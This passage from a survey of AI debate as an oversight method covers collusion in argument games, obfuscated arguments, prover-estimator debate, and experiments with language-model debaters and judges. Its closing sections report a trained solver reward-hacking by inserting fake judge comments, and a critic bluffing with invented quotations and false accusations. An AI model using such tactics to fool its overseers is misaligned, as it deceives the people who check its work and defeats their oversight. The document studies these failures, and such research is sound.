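But these results describe the hardest cases as games grow. In the insurance dispute, anyone could plan the collusion in a few minutes. Colluders can choose which games to fix and avoid the difficult ones, whereas an auditor has to examine whatever they choose. Difficulty also gives a corrupt player an excuse. If an auditor finds a winning move the loser missed, the loser can say there were too many combinations to check, as an honest player might.

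Some collusion needs no computation. In another of Maher's examples, the opponent can answer the proponent's claim with either a winning argument or a losing one. An honest opponent cannot tell which is which, because that depends on the proponent's private arguments. A colluding proponent tells the opponent which one loses. No fair standard can forbid the opponent from choosing the losing argument, since an honest player might choose it too. To detect the collusion, an auditor would need evidence from outside the game, such as a record of a payment or of a conversation between the players, rather than more computing power.

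## Dishonest arguments in debates between AI systems

Mechanism design takes its players as given, but someone who trains an AI system can also change how the player behaves. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate. Each system gives an answer that is too hard for a person to check, and the two then argue over whose answer is better. The person picks a winner, and training reinforces what the winner did. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, systems that learn to win will also learn to tell the truth.

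*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a long change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one step, and they end up disagreeing about which version of a library the program uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

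### What the formal games take for granted

A debate in ordinary language lacks much of what the formal games supply:

| | Formal debate games | Debates between AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The framework or the players' rules settle which argument attacks which. | The judge has to decide whether a reply really answers the point. |
| Winning | A player wins when the opponent has no legal reply, or when the labelling comes out in his favour. | The judge picks the side that seems more convincing and may be wrong. |
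| Comparing arguments | Anyone can see whether two arguments are the same. | A debater can make the same point again in different words. |

Kovařík and Carey (2019) point out in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that a designer can automatically ban a debater from repeating the same text, but needs a judge to stop the debater from rephrasing an earlier point. In Sakama's trial, the winner depended on a ban on repetition. The odd-path rule is also harder to apply, because someone must first decide which passages of a transcript are arguments and which of them attack each other.

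Kovařík and Carey consider Dung's frameworks less relevant to AI debate, partly because the structure of the arguments is given in advance. They want to know how arguments relate to facts about the world, which Dung's theory leaves out. Results carry over to AI debate more easily if they depend only on which arguments have a reply and what the players gain by making them.

In the formal games, a player hides an argument from his opponent, but in AI debates a dishonest debater mainly deceives the judge. In many of these debates, both debaters are copies of the same system and know much the same things, so each can have an unusually accurate opponent model. The judge knows less than either debater, and a debater who realises that the other is hiding something must still convince the judge.

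### Debates about hidden facts

Kovařík and Carey study a simple game in which the world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is a number that depends on some of these features. Both debaters know every feature. They choose their answers at the same time, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N.

The judge starts with correct probabilities for every possible world and updates them after each revelation. If a debater answers a, the opponent answers b, and the judge's final estimate is e, the debater scores |e − b| − |e − a|. The debater's score is therefore positive when their answer is closer to the judge's estimate than the opponent's is.

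The judge can check one feature, so a debater who lied about a feature would lose as soon as the opponent pointed out the lie. Kovařík and Carey therefore leave such lies out of the game. A debater can still mislead the judge by choosing which features to reveal.

One of their examples is a question whose answer is yes only if several features all have the value 1. Suppose an aircraft is safe only if four parts are all sound. All four are, but the judge thinks each has an even chance of being sound. The honest debater answers 1 (certainly safe) and reveals one sound part per turn. The dishonest debater answers 0 (certainly unsafe) and reveals irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the seats.

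| Turns each | Judge's final probability that the aircraft is safe | Honest debater's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | −3/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

With two turns each, the honest debater loses even though everything it revealed was true and relevant. A debater trying to score well would answer 1/4 instead of 1, because the judge will end up believing 1/4. The same is true of its opponent, so both give the same wrong answer and the judge hears no disagreement.

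Kovařík and Carey prove that optimal debaters answer correctly if the answer depends on no more features than each debater can reveal. If it depends on one more, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

Kovařík and Carey's judge treats the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them, so it infers nothing from what a debater leaves out. If a part had been faulty, the debater who called the aircraft unsafe could have won by naming it. A judge who noticed that this debater named no faulty part could infer after a single turn that all four parts were sound.

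Debate can also fail on some questions because the last speaker has a large advantage. Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of switches are on, and the judge expects most switches to be off. Each switch that a debater reveals to be on then reverses the judge's opinion. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this by swapping the order of the speakers. If the debaters' scores change a lot, the debate is probably far from reliable.

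A debater can also stall by revealing a fact that looks damning but has an innocent explanation. The honest debater must then use one or more turns to explain it, and may run out of turns for its own case.

The game works better when each fact is independent evidence for or against a conclusion. Each revealed fact then shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever else the debaters have revealed. Speaking last gives no advantage, and each debater reveals its strongest evidence. The final error depends on the difference between the two sides' unrevealed evidence, so even a short debate can come close to the truth if that evidence is weak or evenly balanced.

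### When honest arguments have dishonest replies

When debaters can lie, the outcome depends on which arguments have a convincing reply. Even if every dishonest argument has an honest refutation, as supporters of debate often assume, honesty isn't necessarily the best strategy, because an honest argument may have a convincing dishonest reply.

Suppose the first debater tells the truth. The second has no honest refutation, so it can only concede or lie. If the winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1, conceding is as bad as losing, so the second debater may as well lie.

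A designer could instead score each reply, giving 1 point for a convincing refutation and taking 1 point from the debater whose argument it refutes. A debater who refutes an argument with a convincing lie then gains a point and loses it only if the opponent refutes the lie, so the liar at worst breaks even.

Raising the penalty to 2 points makes a refuted lie worse than conceding. But the judge can't tell honest replies from dishonest ones, so the same penalty applies to both. Suppose the first debater opens with a lie, and the second can refute it honestly. The second debater earns 1 point for the refutation but then loses 2 if the liar finds a convincing answer. If the chance of that is p, the honest debater can expect 1 − 2p points, ignoring any later replies. When p is more than one half, the honest debater does better to concede and leave the lie unrefuted.

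In the worst case, every argument in a debate has a convincing reply, including the honest ones. A judge then can't tell honest debaters from dishonest ones by their exchange, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy. In the corresponding argumentation framework, every argument has an attacker, so the grounded labelling accepts none. If the debate has a time limit, the debater who speaks last wins.

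Honesty wins if the debate is long enough to reach honest arguments that have no convincing dishonest reply. Researchers disagree about whether such arguments exist on hard questions. Sceptics suspect that a clever enough opponent could find a reply to anything, but they accept that honest replies may be easier to find. If so, honesty could still win in practice, depending on how well the debaters search for arguments and how training rewards them along the way.

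### Flaws that neither debater can find

An honest refutation may also exist but be too hard to find. Barnes described this problem in 2020, and it had arisen without prompting in earlier experiments. Her example, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors.

1. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime.
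2. It divides all the smaller numbers that could be factors into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.
3. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. It has to pick a range to dispute.
4. The dishonest debater divides that range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.

If only one range is wrong in each round, an honest debater who guesses has a one in a million chance of following the error through six rounds. Both debaters know that the argument has a flaw, but neither can locate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this an obfuscated argument.

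In Sakama's game, the honest debater could rebut the conclusion directly by citing the test. In the form of AI debate used in this example, the honest debater can only dispute one of the opponent's smaller claims. This restriction keeps the judge's task small, but it also means the debater can't defeat an argument just by knowing it is wrong.

### Debating about probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, states how likely each combination of true and false smaller claims is. The prover then chooses which claim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover gains points if right and loses points if wrong. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

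In the example of the large number, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true, on the assumption that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be that one. This fits its belief that the number is not prime. If the prover picks a claim, that claim will probably be true, and the estimator will be wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that claim in the same way, the error falls to about 1 point. A prover that also cannot find the flaw therefore cannot exploit the estimator's uncertainty.

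Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep its average gains low with a comparable amount of computation. To prove that an honest prover can also win, they need two assumptions:

- **Provability:** the prover can divide the question in such a way that it knows the correct answer to every smaller claim.
- **Stability:** small doubts about the smaller claims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.

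Suppose someone claims that most studies of a drug support it, and two thirds of them do. Overturning this majority requires rejecting a quarter of the supporting studies, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 in this case. By contrast, ρ is 100 for an argument with 100 steps that must all be correct. A dishonest estimator may be able to defeat such an argument, even when it is correct, by casting 1 per cent doubt on each step.

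When stability fails, the rules therefore err towards rejecting the prover's argument, even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that long mathematical proofs may need a separate check by computer, with debate reserved for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. A July 2026 revision also corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

The word "comparable" allows for a lot of extra computation. The bound on the estimator's computation grows more than eightfold with each additional claim in a round, so the prover can divide a question into only a few parts at a time. The guarantee also covers average results, not every debate. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its construction requires knowing the correct answers, so nobody could use it in practice. Ordinary training would have to find such an estimator some other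 way.

### Language models that defend false answers

Experimenters can measure how often a false answer wins by assigning one to a debater. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in each pair. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, and the two wrote simultaneously because judges in Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates had tended to favour the second speaker.

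Each human judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. Language models judged the same debates. The last column of the table shows the share of judgements that favoured the false side after the debate.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | False side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 42.4% |
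| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 52.5% |

Debate significantly improved accuracy for people and GPT-5.2, and significantly reduced it for the small model Gemma-3-4B. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, but the drop could be due to chance. When a single model argued for one answer and took questions from the judge, people's accuracy did not improve (51 per cent before and 49 per cent after).

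Human judges were still wrong in more than two fifths of cases. Grouping the judges and weighting their votes by confidence raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3 per cent, so the false side still won more than a third of the time. A supervisor could also discard uncertain verdicts. In a larger pool of human judges, 61.3 per cent were correct after the debate, but among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74.0 per cent were correct.

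In another condition, Carro and colleagues told the model judges what to believe about the general topic. When Claude Sonnet 4 started from a false belief, it chose the true statement in 13.1 per cent of cases before reading the debate and 8.1 per cent after. Judges that started from a true belief improved slightly, so for Claude, debate strengthened whichever belief it had been given. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent correct when it started from a false belief, but it was still usually wrong.

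These figures measure how often debaters won while defending false statements. Nobody checked whether those debaters believed the statements, so their arguments may not have been dishonest. The 2025 experiment did record the debaters' beliefs, but its questions had no agreed answers. To measure how often dishonest arguments defeat honest ones, an experimenter would need to know both what is true and what each debater believes.

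The debaters also could not choose which side to argue. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided this by letting one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and another decide whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this setup with one in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

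The critic helped in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Neither side had to defend an answer it thought false, so the experiment did not measure how often dishonest arguments won.

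### Training debaters to win

A model that is only instructed to debate may argue less effectively than one that has practised. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained to win. Judges did not become more accurate when a single model was trained to persuade them without an opponent.

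In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems. The same model played both solver and critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the remaining share, apart from penalties for faulty formatting or excessive length.

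Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, a pattern researchers call reward hacking. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic.

The judge's verdicts stayed much closer to the correct answers when there was a critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic, compared with 72.6 per cent without one and 77.3 per cent when its reward came from the correct answers. With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice than the higher peak because a trainer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop.

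However, the critic did not become honest. In one version, it was told to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real errors. It often conceded at first but rarely did so by the end, because its reward rose whenever the judge rejected a solution. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped and to quibble over the wording of problems. Critics told to attack the solution ended up behaving the same way.

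Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic relied mostly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. The judge was more accurate when the solver could reply, although the solver also resorted to writing in capital letters and making accusations.

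In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, debaters will by default learn to exploit the judge.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to argue for the truth. They rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. It improved only slowly, although a critic trained simply to classify solutions learned to do so accurately. The difficulty was therefore in persuading the judge. They suspect that the judge responded too little or too inconsistently to the critic's arguments for the critic to learn from it.
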